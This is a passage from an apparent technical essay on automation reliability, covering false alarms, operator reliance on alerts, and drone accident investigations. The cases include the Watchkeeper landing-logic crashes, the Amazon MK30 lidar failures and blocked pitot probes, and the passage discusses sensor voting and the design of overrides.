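These students still acted on 93 percent of true alarms, unlike the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf, which people often use to explain such results. They lost accuracy mainly through commission errors, acting on 35 percent of false alarms. Their extra checking before an alarm need not reflect general distrust either. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in nine out of ten trials, so a student could reasonably read the gauge early, expecting to have to judge an alarm soon.

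Other experiments only partly agree. In Wickens, Dixon and Johnson's *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006), software looked for military targets alongside a drone operator. According to Dixon and colleagues, false alarms disrupted the operator's other tasks at least as much as misses did. However, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) reports a baggage-screening experiment that found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses, although people who used a miss-prone aid responded faster when a target was present.

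False alarms are probably worse when the operator has to interrupt other work to check them, as in most of the drone simulations, than when the operator is already looking at the relevant image, as in baggage screening. Designers should still take misses seriously. The laboratory score gives a missed failure roughly the same weight as a needless response, but losing a drone's engine is far worse than checking a gauge unnecessarily.

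### The 70 percent rule

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable tends to be worse than none, a rule designers still find convenient. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid significantly helped or hurt. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

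Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, tested the rule for the FAA, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They measured how much each aid helped, instead of only whether the effect was significant. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained:

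d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated benefit crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier figure. But the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. All the negative effects came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their collaborators, and without those studies there was no crossover point to estimate. Aids that were right 67 percent of the time helped people greatly in a simple visual search but made almost no difference to air traffic controllers.

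The formula also fits the drone simulations poorly. It predicts a large benefit, about 1.05, for an aid that is 80 percent reliable. Dixon and Wickens's drone operators had such an aid, but its effects were −0.33 and −0.02, neither statistically significant. One likely reason is that the drone operators had several tasks at once, while people in most of the experiments with large benefits had only one.

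An aid's measured reliability also depends on how much credit it gets for correctly staying silent. Dixon and Wickens's worse aids were 64 percent reliable by a count that, judging from Rein and colleagues' figures, gave no such credit. The same aids would score far higher if every quiet minute counted as a correct answer. The FAA's software passed the 65 percent test when Rein and colleagues gave it generous credit for correct silence and failed when they gave it none.

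The experiments show that an aid can make a busy operator perform worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* warns that operators may keep using an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. That threshold is too uncertain to use as a design standard. A manufacturer would learn more by testing its own operators with and without the aid, at a realistic workload.

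### One real alarm in eleven

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the roll sensors, and this holds even for a much more accurate detector. Suppose that a drone develops a particular fault once in 1,000 flight hours. A detector catches 99 percent of these faults and sounds falsely in 1 percent of the hours without one. (The numbers are invented.) Over 100,000 hours, it would produce these results:

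| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only about 9 percent of alarms are real (99 ÷ (99 + 999)), even though the detector is right in 99 percent of hours, far above any proposed threshold. When it is silent, it is wrong only once in almost 99,000 hours. An operator should therefore rely on it almost completely when it is silent and doubt it when it sounds.

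Someone who flies 500 hours a year would hear this alarm five or six times a year, but only about one alarm every two years would be real. The chance that his first ten alarms are all false is 39 percent, so he could easily learn to ignore the alarm.

If the operator ignores every alarm, he will be right 91 percent of the time and will miss every fault that the detector catches. Whether this is reasonable depends on what he must give up or risk to respond. If a real fault would destroy a $1 million aircraft, ignoring an alarm carries an expected loss of about $90,000, so landing early for a few thousand dollars is clearly better. But if responding means abandoning another emergency or descending over a town, he may have good reason to wait. Even a sensible policy of ignoring alarms can end in a fatal crash, because the one real alarm sounds the same as the ten false ones.

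Catching all 100 faults instead of 99 would still leave only 9 percent of alarms real, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half of them real. Experiments provide little evidence about alarms that are wrong this often, because laboratories need frequent faults to finish an experiment in an afternoon. Rein and colleagues found no significant link between the share of real alarms and an aid's benefit, but the share was at least 23 percent in all of their studies.

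### Grading alarms and showing confidence

A second detector can help an operator tell which alarms to believe. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, both will sound for about 98 of the 100 faults and for only 10 of the hours without a fault. About 91 percent of these joint alarms will be real. Exactly one of the two will sound for 2 faults and for nearly 2,000 hours without a fault. A designer could use a loud warning when both sound and a quiet caution when only one does. An operator who ignored every caution would miss about 2 faults in 100.

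This depends on the detectors' errors being independent. If water in a shared connector sets off both, a joint alarm may be no more believable than a single one. Designers also have to distinguish how likely a fault is from how urgent it would be. After Nogales, the NTSB asked for alerts ordered by urgency, but a single color scale cannot show both urgency and likelihood, and a probable minor fault needs a different label from an improbable engine fire.

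A system could tell the operator how often its alarms are right instead of grading them. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined earlier experiments and found that people already adjust to how reliable alarms are. When more of the alarms were real, people were more likely to act on them without checking, and they checked more when the automation performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who received likelihood information adjusted only slightly faster than those who learned from experience.

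The benefit may have been small partly because people in the experiments got feedback and could learn from one trial to the next. The operator in the invented example gets five or six alarms a year and may never find out whether an alarm he ignored was real. Likelihood information could be more useful to him, although Schuler's results do not establish this. The likelihood figure would also have to come from actual flights, since a detector's false-alarm rate in rain or turbulence may differ from its rate on a test bench.

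### Making evidence easy to check

Operators can check an alarm only if they can see the evidence behind it. Wickens and colleagues' pilots seem to have spent extra seconds on the gauges after a suspect alarm. Most flights would leave time for this, but not if the evidence were spread over several screens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. A display could therefore show the camera image or the sensor trace beside the recommendation, and make rejecting it as quick as accepting it.

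Visible evidence is not enough, however, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether reminders, training or a partner would make people use such evidence. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some were told that they must check each instruction, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

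The word "Verify" had no significant effect, and neither did adding a second person or telling students that they must verify. The second person had multiplication problems to do as well as helping to monitor, so the experiment did not test a partner whose only job was to check. Training about the errors themselves reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

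A warning about bad advice can remind operators to check an instruction when it appears. An omission error gives no such cue, because nothing happens on the screen when the operator should act. Training could also include unannounced failures of the aid, so that operators practice finding faults it doesn't report. This would teach them not to rely on the aid's silence, but the extra checking takes attention from other tasks. In the drone simulation, pilots with the miss-prone alarm directed a fifth of their gaze at the gauges. For a detector that misses only one fault in 100, too much of this training would make operators worse at their other tasks. Crews can also make the reverse of an automation bias error by overriding automation that is working correctly.

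### Accountability and judgment before advice

Mosier and colleagues told some of their airline pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, however, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with, so the correlation does not show that an employer can produce the feeling. Accountability also cannot help much if the operator lacks the time or data to check.

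A system can instead ask for the operator's own judgment before it shows its advice. This forces him to look at the evidence at least once before the advice can influence what he sees. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this order in an experiment with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail. They then receive a correct or incorrect recommendation, given with high or low confidence and labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst.

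Because participants answer before seeing the advice, researchers can tell whether bad advice changed a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. But they cannot tell whether answering first makes participants less likely to be misled. For that, they would need to compare these participants with a second group that sees the advice immediately.

Asking for the operator's opinion first also takes time and attention. It suits decisions that can wait, such as identifying a target in a still picture, and designers could reserve it for those where an error would be hard to reverse. But when an engine fails at low altitude, the operator should hear the alarm at once. Asking first also does not prevent omission errors, because a system that misses a fault will not ask the operator about it.

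## False landings and missed landings: Watchkeeper and Amazon's MK30

Software that decides whether an aircraft has landed can make the same two kinds of error as an alarm. In a false landing, it registers a touchdown while the aircraft is still in the air. In a missed landing, it fails to register that the aircraft is on the ground. An operator who hears an alarm can look at a gauge before acting, but landing software usually acts on its own decision at once, so an error can wreck the aircraft before anyone can check.

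The decision has to be quick because an aircraft needs different commands on the ground. If a delivery drone's propellers keep spinning after it touches down, it may tip over or hurt somebody nearby. A winged aircraft has to reduce power, steer with its wheels and stop before the runway ends, and at 55 knots it covers more than 90 feet a second. The same commands can crash an aircraft that is still flying. The Fire Scout crash in 2000 resulted from a mode error of this kind, made by software instead of a person.

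### How Watchkeeper detects a touchdown

The simplest landing detector is a switch that closes when the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Watchkeeper, a British Army reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of 36 feet, has such a switch on its nosewheel but uses it only to keep its laser and radar from transmitting on the ground. Its manufacturer, Thales UK, relied on software to detect touchdown because it had seen wheel switches fail on an earlier drone, the Hermes 450. The Army also wanted Watchkeeper to use rough landing strips, where a switch of that design was more likely to break.

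The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official investigation of one of the crashes, explains how the software works:

1. The landing phase begins at the "connect point", the last point on the route home, while the aircraft is still a few hundred feet up. There the software turns on two laser altimeters, which measure height by reflecting light off the ground.
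2. When the lasers read less than 1 meter for a tenth of a second, the software opens a "ground touch window", a short period in which it can register a touchdown.
3. During the window, it looks for the jolt of the main wheels hitting the runway and the drop of the nose that follows. It takes a measure of vertical acceleration, in meters per second squared, and subtracts the pitch rate, in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. A result above 7 counts as a touch.
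4. The software then checks for a bounce. After a bounce, it waits for a second, smaller jolt before it registers the aircraft as on the ground.
5. Once the aircraft has this status, the tail surfaces push the nose down so that the nosewheel can steer, and the engine goes to idle. A hook catches a cable across the runway, because the aircraft has no wheel brakes.

If the aircraft has not completed these steps within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser reading, the software commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away to try again.

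A gust can jolt an aircraft in flight, and a laser can give a low reading by reflecting off something other than the runway. Requiring both a jolt and a low reading makes a false landing unlikely, as long as the two errors rarely happen together.

The software can also abort a landing for 19 other reasons, such as an inaccurate position or a lost data link. Operators can switch off 12 of the 20 checks individually, but not the other eight, which include the 2.8-second limit. However, a "master override" makes the software ignore all 20, and then only the crew can abort the landing.

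### WK031: a wet runway and a master override

On October 16, 2014, civilian operators were flying Watchkeeper WK031 on a training flight from West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. Forecasters expected thunderstorms, so the crew decided to bring it back after 90 minutes. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the crew worried about how the lasers would perform over a wet runway, because a discrepancy in the height readings would make the software abort the landing. They selected the override for that check, and then the master override as well.

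Besides suppressing aborts, the master override makes the software reject both lasers and rely on GPS height if the lasers fail or disagree late in an approach. To allow for GPS error, the software then opens the ground touch window at 20 meters instead of 1. At Watchkeeper's usual approach speed and angle, the last meter of descent takes one or two seconds, while the last 20 meters take about 18. The period in which a gust could produce a false touchdown is therefore roughly ten times as long.

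In turbulent air, WK031's software registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. It pushed the nose down, and the aircraft dived into the runway. The control station display indicated a landing, and the crew learned of the crash only when someone reported it on the airport's radio. They then tried to cut the engine, with no effect.

The crew had a plausible reason to distrust the lasers, and the first override dealt with that problem, but the master override removed protections unrelated to the wet runway. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the crew wanted to guarantee a landing before the storm arrived. A Thales presentation after the crash recommended the master override when a go-around might increase the risk to life. Because nobody was on board, another circuit would mainly have put the aircraft at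 risk, although a drone that loses control in a storm can also hurt people on the ground.

### WK006: on the ground at 325 feet

A year later, on November 2, 2015, an Army crew flew another Watchkeeper, WK006, from Boscombe Down in southern England in thick fog. The captain saw the fog as a good opportunity to show two newly qualified operators the aircraft's radar, which can make images through cloud. When the aircraft returned, cloud still covered the airfield below 100 feet. The ground equipment that normally guides the landing was out of service, but the aircraft could land using GPS. The crew followed their reference cards and overrode the ground-proximity check, because cloud was known to trigger it falsely.

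WK006 made three approaches. Each time it reached the connect point, more than 300 feet up, both lasers gave a height of less than 1 meter:

| Approach | Laser readings | What the software registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | No touchdown | Automatic go-around |
| Second | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | Touchdown, then a bounce | Automatic go-around |
| Third | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | Touchdown, a bounce, then on the ground | Crash |

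Both lasers were working, but their light was reflecting off the cloud just below the aircraft. The manufacturer rated the lasers as effective from 1 to 50 meters, with a maximum range of 80 meters, and the connect point was about 110 meters up. From that height, the lasers were therefore unlikely to measure the distance to the ground correctly, and any reading under a meter was almost certainly wrong.

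The false touchdowns also required an apparent jolt, which the aircraft itself produced. It reached the connect point above its planned descent path and pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to correct this. Suppose the acceleration measure was −4, an invented figure. Subtracting a pitch rate of −12 gives 8, which is over the threshold of 7 even though nothing has touched the aircraft.

On the first two approaches, the 2.8-second limit expired and the aircraft climbed away. After discussing this with the officer who had authorized the flight, the crew selected the master override to prevent another abort. On the third approach, the limit expired again, but the software did not abort the landing. Less than a second later, it registered the aircraft as on the ground when the aircraft was at 325 feet.

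For the next 57 seconds, WK006 descended normally with this false status. At 136 feet, the software detected that the laser readings were inconsistent and rejected both lasers, but it kept the "on the ground" status it had derived from them. At 23 feet, the aircraft should have begun to level off. Because its status was already "on the ground", it skipped this step and pushed its nose down. It hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees and was damaged beyond economical repair. Nobody was hurt.

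The Defence Safety Authority's investigators named the software's logic, its use of the lasers at the connect point and the cloud as causal factors. They considered the decision to fly with low cloud forecast a contributory factor.

The crew had other options on the third approach. The go-arounds were working, and the aircraft had taken off with enough fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The captain reported feeling pressure to land within the allotted time, but theirs was the only flight still due, so the airfield would probably have granted an extension. The crew did not discuss waiting for a gap in the cloud. But the weather seemed unlikely to improve, it would be dark within 90 minutes, and neither they nor the ground crew were used to recovering the aircraft at night.

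They also had little chance of diagnosing the problem from their displays. After each abort they saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which didn't indicate that the software had mistaken a cloud for a runway. On the second and third approaches, "Air Jump" also appeared briefly. This meant the software had registered a touchdown and a bounce, but a crew could work that out only if they knew the landing logic.

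Several latent failures had made the accident more likely. The Register quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, as saying Thales's documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down or the official responsible for the type's airworthiness. The military had issued safety advice in February 2015, after the loss of WK031, but the full report on that crash, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out nine months after WK006 crashed.

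### WK050: a landing the software missed

The opposite error led to the loss of another Watchkeeper, WK050, at West Wales Airport on June 13, 2018. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, which reprints a BBC article, quotes the official report. The aircraft landed beyond its planned touchdown point and veered to the right, but the software did not register the landing. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the software began an automatic go-around, powering up the engine, and the aircraft took off again. At 40 feet the pilot cut the engine, and the aircraft glided over a road and into a tree, less than a mile from a school that was holding its sports day.

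The investigators concluded that pressing the engine cut caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, they found, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and could have tried to land again. (Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) paraphrases this in a way that reverses its meaning, suggesting that the go-around would have worked if the crew had taken control.)

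The verdict is fair about the last chance to save the aircraft, but like the NTSB's probable cause at Nogales, it gives more weight to the operator's final action than to the condition that prompted it. If the software had registered the landing, the pilot would have had no go-around to interrupt. He had a few seconds to judge an aircraft that had landed, swerved and taken off again without a command. Cutting the engine would have been sensible if the aircraft had actually been out of control.

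Outside engineers have less information about this case than about the one at Boscombe Down. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report in response to a freedom of information request but redacted parts of it, in some places to protect a contractor's technical details.

In all three Watchkeeper crashes, the crew stopped or prevented a go-around. The crews of WK031 and WK006 prevented one by selecting the master override in advance, and the pilot of WK050 stopped one by cutting the engine. A go-around gives the crew time to find out what is wrong, although it does not fix a faulty sensor or clear a cloud.

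### Two Amazon drones in the rain

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The drones measured their height with lidar, which works much like Watchkeeper's laser altimeters. The NTSB found that a software update had made the lidar more likely to give false altitude readings in rain. The readings indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software shut off their propellers at around 200 feet. An object dropped from that height lands in about three and a half seconds, so a remote operator could not have saved either drone.

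Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that Amazon's earlier model, the MK27, also had squat switches, metal prongs underneath that detected contact with the ground. People familiar with the program told Bloomberg that Amazon had left the switches off the MK30 and that they might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading. A spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident.

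Amazon has a point, because the switches' effect would have depended on how the software used them. If the software had required a closed switch before stopping the propellers, false lidar readings alone could not have caused the crashes. But if it had let two lidar readings override one switch, both drones would still have fallen. Still, removing the switches took away the only landing sensor that rain was unlikely to affect in the same way as the lidar.

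Amazon suspended drone deliveries in January 2025 and later said that dust in Arizona, like rain, could have caused wrong altitude readings. In October 2025, two MK30s hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, but that accident involved detecting an obstacle in flight, so it doesn't show whether Amazon had fixed its landing detection.

### Two-out-of-three voting

A common way to tolerate a bad sensor is to install three and act only when at least two agree. Suppose that each sensor falsely indicates a landing with probability 0.001 on a given flight, and misses a real landing with probability 0.01. If the sensors' errors are independent, different rules give these results. (The numbers are invented.)

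| Rule for registering a landing | False landings per million flights | Missed landings per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two sensors | about 2,000 | 100 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 19,900 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 | about 300 |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but voting among three sensors reduces both. The false-landing figure is about 3 in a million because there are three possible pairs of sensors, and the probability that both sensors in a given pair are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001.

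This result depends heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false readings come from a condition that affects all three at once. That condition occurs with probability 0.0001, or 100 times in a million flights, and makes the vote wrong every time. The remaining independent errors add only about 2 more false landings, so the total is more than 30 times as high as before.

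The sensors do not even have to fail at exactly the same moments. Suppose instead that it rains on one flight in 100, and that each sensor gives a false reading on a tenth of rainy flights and never on dry ones. Its overall error rate is still 0.001. Even if the three sensors' errors are otherwise independent, at least two will be wrong on 2.8 percent of rainy flights. That makes 280 false landings per million flights overall, whereas an engineer who measured each sensor's average error rate and assumed independence would have predicted 3.

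The assumption failed badly for WK006. Its two lasers gave a false height of less than a meter on three approaches in a row, six false readings in all. If each laser had erred independently once in 1,000 approaches, the chance of this would have been one in a billion billion. Having two lasers protected against one breaking but not against cloud, and a third would probably have given the same false reading. Drones in a fleet can also fail together. The two MK30s had the same sensors and the same new software and were flying in the same rain, which is most likely why they crashed within minutes of each other.

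### Different sensors and cross-checks

Combining different kinds of sensor makes shared errors rarer, because cloud that makes a laser read low does not close a wheel switch, and a rough strip can break the switch without affecting the laser. Thales's objection to the switch still matters, because software that requires a signal from a broken switch will miss real landings. In the table, requiring two sensors to agree prevents nearly all false landings but almost doubles the number of missed landings compared with a single sensor. Simply adding a mandatory switch to Watchkeeper might have saved WK006 but caused more accidents like that of WK050. It would be better to give the switch one vote of three, with the other two coming from different kinds of measurement.

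Watchkeeper had other measurements that could have exposed the error. GPS and air pressure both showed WK006 hundreds of feet up when the lasers read less than a meter. The Defence Safety Authority faulted the software for not comparing these heights at the connect point. GPS height can be wrong by several meters, but here the discrepancy was more than 100 meters. A rule to ignore the lasers whenever GPS height was above 50 meters would have kept the window closed. A similar rule could have helped the MK30s, which were around 200 feet up, if they had a reliable second source of height.

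Comparing the two lasers earlier in the approach would also have helped. Later in an approach, a difference of more than 0.2 meters triggers a caution. At the connect point, WK006's lasers differed by 0.32, 0.53 and 0.60 meters. With the master override on, an earlier check would have delayed the ground touch window until the aircraft was at 20 meters. WK006 would then have avoided the false touchdown near 325 feet but faced the same risk from gusts as WK031.

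Height checks would have helped little with WK031, because 10 to 15 feet is within the error the designers allowed for GPS. Close to the ground, the aircraft's movement is better evidence. An aircraft on a runway stops descending, but WK006 sank more than 300 feet after its software registered it as on the ground. The software could have kept checking for descent and canceled the on-ground status.

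It could also test its conclusion before acting fully on it. A drone with propellers like the MK30's could cut its thrust by a fifth for half a second. If it were on the ground, it would stay where it was, but if it were still in the air, it would sink about 10 inches and reach about 3 feet per second. An accelerometer can detect that, and the software could then restore power. The half-second delay matters little when landing on a lawn. The test suits a winged aircraft landing at 55 knots less well, because the aircraft would use up nearly 50 feet of runway in that time, and pushing the nose down gently near the ground is riskier than briefly reducing thrust.

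### Narrower overrides

Operators need overrides because automatic checks give false alarms. Without an override, WK006 might have aborted every approach until the cloud lifted or its fuel ran out. But the crew wanted to stop only the repeated timeouts, and the one control that could do so also switched off every other automatic abort.

With a narrower override, the crew could have made the software ignore the lasers and land by GPS. The Defence Safety Authority's investigators thought the aircraft should be able to land this way. The override would have removed the false readings and kept the 2.8-second limit as protection against a false touchdown. But the crew would have needed to know that the lasers were the problem, which they could not tell from "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

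An override's name should also describe what it does. The master override suppressed aborts, but it could also make the software treat a jolt 20 meters up as a touchdown, which few operators would guess. Watchkeeper's individual overrides had a more basic fault that was already known. The controls for ground proximity and altitude deviation were swapped, so an operator who relied on the label could switch off the wrong protection.

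An override could also expire after each approach. The WK006 crew selected the ground-proximity override before the first landing attempt, and it stayed on for the rest of the flight. If it had expired after each go-around, they would have had to decide whether they still wanted it. The extra step would add work when a crew is busy, and people who select the same override several times may stop thinking about it, but the consequences of the master override are serious enough to justify the step.

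### Regression tests in rain

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to check that what used to work still does. The MK30 crashes are a strong argument for running regression tests in rain, since the NTSB connected the false readings to an update. The crashes happened at a test site, where such faults are supposed to be found, but ideally a cheaper test would have found this one first.

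Test flights alone are a poor way to find a rare fault. If a new version gave a false landing on one rainy flight in 100, a team would still have a 5 percent chance of completing 300 rainy flights without seeing one. Engineers can also spray water in front of a sensor on the ground, or run the new software on readings recorded during earlier flights in rain, fog and dust. A computer might process thousands of recorded landings in only a few hours. Recordings cannot show how a changed sensor setting would alter the readings, so some testing in real rain is still necessary.

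Engineers could have run the essential test for WK006 without bad weather, by giving the software a laser height of half a meter and a GPS height of 110 meters and checking that it did not register a landing. But they would have had to think of that combination first. Garwood warned that the flawed logic still carried an undefined risk unless someone could show that no other conditions would produce a false touchdown. Testing known cases one by one cannot show that, which is a good reason to change the rule itself so that no low laser reading can count as a landing when the aircraft is clearly high up.

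### Displaying the next action

WK006's crew had nearly a minute to save the aircraft. The software registered it as on the ground at 325 feet but took no drastic action until 23 feet. During that time, the crew's abort command still worked despite the master override. A display reading "Status: on the ground. GPS height: 325 feet. Next action: nose down" would have given them a clear reason to use it. After two Watchkeepers crashed in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticized Thales and the Ministry of Defence for giving operators "a disproportionate level of complexity", Janes reported. A useful display would therefore replace some of the existing messages instead of adding to them.

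The pilot of WK050 needed to know that the software had commanded the climb. A message such as "Landing not registered, going around" might have persuaded him not to intervene, if he had time to read it and believed it. An operator who has just watched the software fail to register a landing has some reason to distrust its next message. A spoken message would at least let him keep his eyes on the aircraft's flight data or camera picture.

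Designers could go further and ask the operator to confirm before cutting the engine during a go-around. This might have prevented the WK050 crash, but it would delay an operator who needed to stop a runaway aircraft. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) describes how little time an operator can have. A Peregrine helicopter drone was hovering autonomously at 60 feet behind HMS Lancaster when a computer error sent it down toward the sea. Its operators were already in position to land it by hand, and one of them, Lt Cdr Hill, saw it start to fall. They saved it one or two feet above the water, and he estimated that another quarter of a second would have been too late. If they had needed to answer a confirmation message first, they would probably have lost the aircraft. It is therefore safer to ask for confirmation only before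 an engine cut in the air, and to let the operator take manual control immediately.

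## Bad airspeed data and a failed backup: Watchkeeper, 2017

The Peregrine's operators saved their aircraft because they could fly it by hand. Watchkeeper's crews could only send their aircraft destinations and heights, and its software did all the flying. In early 2017, two more Watchkeepers crashed into Cardigan Bay, off the Welsh coast, within seven weeks of each other. One was flying on false airspeed readings, and on the other a backup computer took over in a mode meant for use on the ground.

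### From air pressure to airspeed

A wing's lift depends on airspeed, the speed of the air flowing over it, which can differ greatly from the aircraft's speed over the ground. An aircraft flying at 35 meters per second (m/s) into a 15 m/s headwind covers only 20 meters of ground each second. GPS measures only ground speed, so most aircraft measure airspeed with a pitot probe, a tube that points into the oncoming air.

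The air pushing into the open end of the tube gives the total pressure. Other openings, which do not face the airflow, give the static pressure, the ordinary pressure of the surrounding air. Subtracting static from total pressure gives the dynamic pressure, q, and the airspeed follows from it:

v = √(2q/ρ)

Here ρ is the density of the air, about 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter at sea level. At 35 m/s, q is about 750 pascals. If a fault raises the measured value to 1,000 pascals, the formula gives about 40 m/s. An autopilot set to hold 35 m/s will reduce power or raise the nose, slowing an aircraft that was already at the right speed. If the measurement stays 250 pascals too high, the reading will settle at 35 m/s while the aircraft is flying at about 29 m/s.

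A larger error can slow the aircraft until it stalls, when the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and much of the lift disappears. Watchkeeper's stall speed was about 43 knots (22 m/s). An error of 450 pascals would be enough to slow the aircraft from 35 m/s to that speed.

A blocked tube can easily cause errors of this size. If water seals the tube and traps the air behind it, the total pressure stays constant while the static pressure falls by about 12 pascals for every meter the aircraft climbs. A climb of only 70 feet adds about 250 pascals to the difference between the two pressures, which makes the airspeed reading too high. A descent makes the reading too low.

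### WK042: moisture in both probes

On February 3, 2017, a Thales crew flew WK042 from West Wales Airport to test a new de-icing system, which meant searching for cloud where ice might form. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), the aircraft climbed to 8,800 feet with no ice reported. The wind there reached the permitted limit of 45 knots, and the crew decided to descend. On the way down, the aircraft flew through sleet and then rain.

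Watchkeeper had two heated pitot probes of different designs, one on the nose and one on the side of the fuselage. Two electronic units each measured the pressure from both probes, so the flight computer received four readings of total pressure. This protected against a broken electronic unit, but one blocked probe would make two of the four readings wrong, and the same rain could block both probes. The investigators thought droplets had entered the tubes. The heaters may have added to the problem by evaporating water near the tip, which then condensed in colder parts farther back.

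For the last ten minutes of the flight, WK042 repeatedly climbed and descended by about 200 feet, taking 27 seconds on average for each cycle. The investigators explained the likely sequence:

1. The airspeed reading is too high, so the software reduces power and raises the nose.
2. The aircraft slows and climbs. Static pressure falls, which raises the false reading further.
3. The blockage shifts, or the software rejects the bad measurement, and the reading suddenly drops to the true, low speed.
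4. The software lowers the nose and adds power. As the aircraft descends, the tube blocks again and the reading becomes too low, so the software keeps the nose down until the next correction.

The airspeed reading was therefore sometimes too high and sometimes too low during these cycles. At the end, WK042's true airspeed fell below its stall speed while the software was using a significantly higher figure. The left wing dropped by more than 70 degrees, and the aircraft fell into the sea.

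Watchkeeper had automatic stall protection. If its airspeed fell to within 1 m/s of stall speed, or the wing met the air at too steep an angle, the software applied full power and limited how far the nose could point up. The protection activated more than 30 times in the last ten minutes, sometimes unnecessarily. It did not activate before the final stall because it relied on the same false air data as the rest of the flight software.

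Search teams never found the flight computer, so nobody knows what each sensor was reading. Investigators estimated the true airspeed by subtracting the wind, which they worked out from weather radar, from the aircraft's GPS velocity. This gave only a range, but the lowest estimates coincided with the loss of control. They also thought it highly likely that the left tail surface had jammed or been damaged about three minutes before the crash. That may have made the aircraft harder to control, though they could not say how much.

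The false airspeed also confused the early investigation. The manufacturer's engineers first suspected a violent gust, because the recorded wind had swung by 73 degrees and strengthened from 37 to 53 knots in 27 seconds. But Watchkeeper calculated the wind partly from its own airspeed, and the weather radar showed no such change, so the blocked probes almost certainly produced the apparent gust.

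### A caution that cleared after 14 seconds

At 10:39, more than half an hour before the crash, the ground station displayed a caution that the computer had rejected at least one pressure reading. The payload operator correctly read out the instruction for this caution, which was to land as soon as possible. But the caution had cleared after 14 seconds, and the commander chose to continue the trial. The Defence Safety Authority listed this decision as a contributory factor.

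The decision is understandable, since Watchkeeper crews often saw cautions clear without further effect. But even a blockage that clears means that water is getting into the probe. Turning back at 10:39 would probably have saved the aircraft by shortening its time in cloud, although it would still have had to descend through some cloud.

In the final minutes, warnings appeared faster than the crew could acknowledge them. Their reference cards were 265 pages long, compared with 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter, and the payload operator struggled to find the right one. The cards' advice was also hard to reconcile. If the computer rejected one, two or three pressure readings, the crew were to land as soon as possible, but if it rejected all four, they were to maneuver gently and check that they could still control the aircraft.

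The investigators concluded that by then the crew could not have saved the aircraft. A pilot who distrusts the airspeed reading can usually hold the nose level and set a power known to give a safe speed. Operators could do this with Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450, but not with Watchkeeper, which also did not respond to their commands whenever its stall protection was active. The crew did keep the aircraft over the sea, where it could not hurt anyone on the ground.

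The crew's decision to continue also matters less than the design and the limits they had been given. WK042 was within all of its permitted weather limits when it crashed. The flight permit advised caution in rain of 8 millimeters an hour or more. Less than 5 millimeters an hour fell in the area, and the crew could not measure rainfall from the ground station. The designers had not fitted moisture traps, which are common on helicopters, because they thought both probes were highly unlikely to block at once. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had calculated how likely this was or studied what would happen if both probes blocked.

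### The X200: three stalls in four minutes

In January 2019, a blocked pitot system also brought down an X200, a survey drone with a 10-foot wingspan, in Queensland, Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Collision with terrain involving an Insitu ScanEagle X200 unmanned aircraft system* (2019), attributes the blockage to grease and a fragment of a sealing ring.

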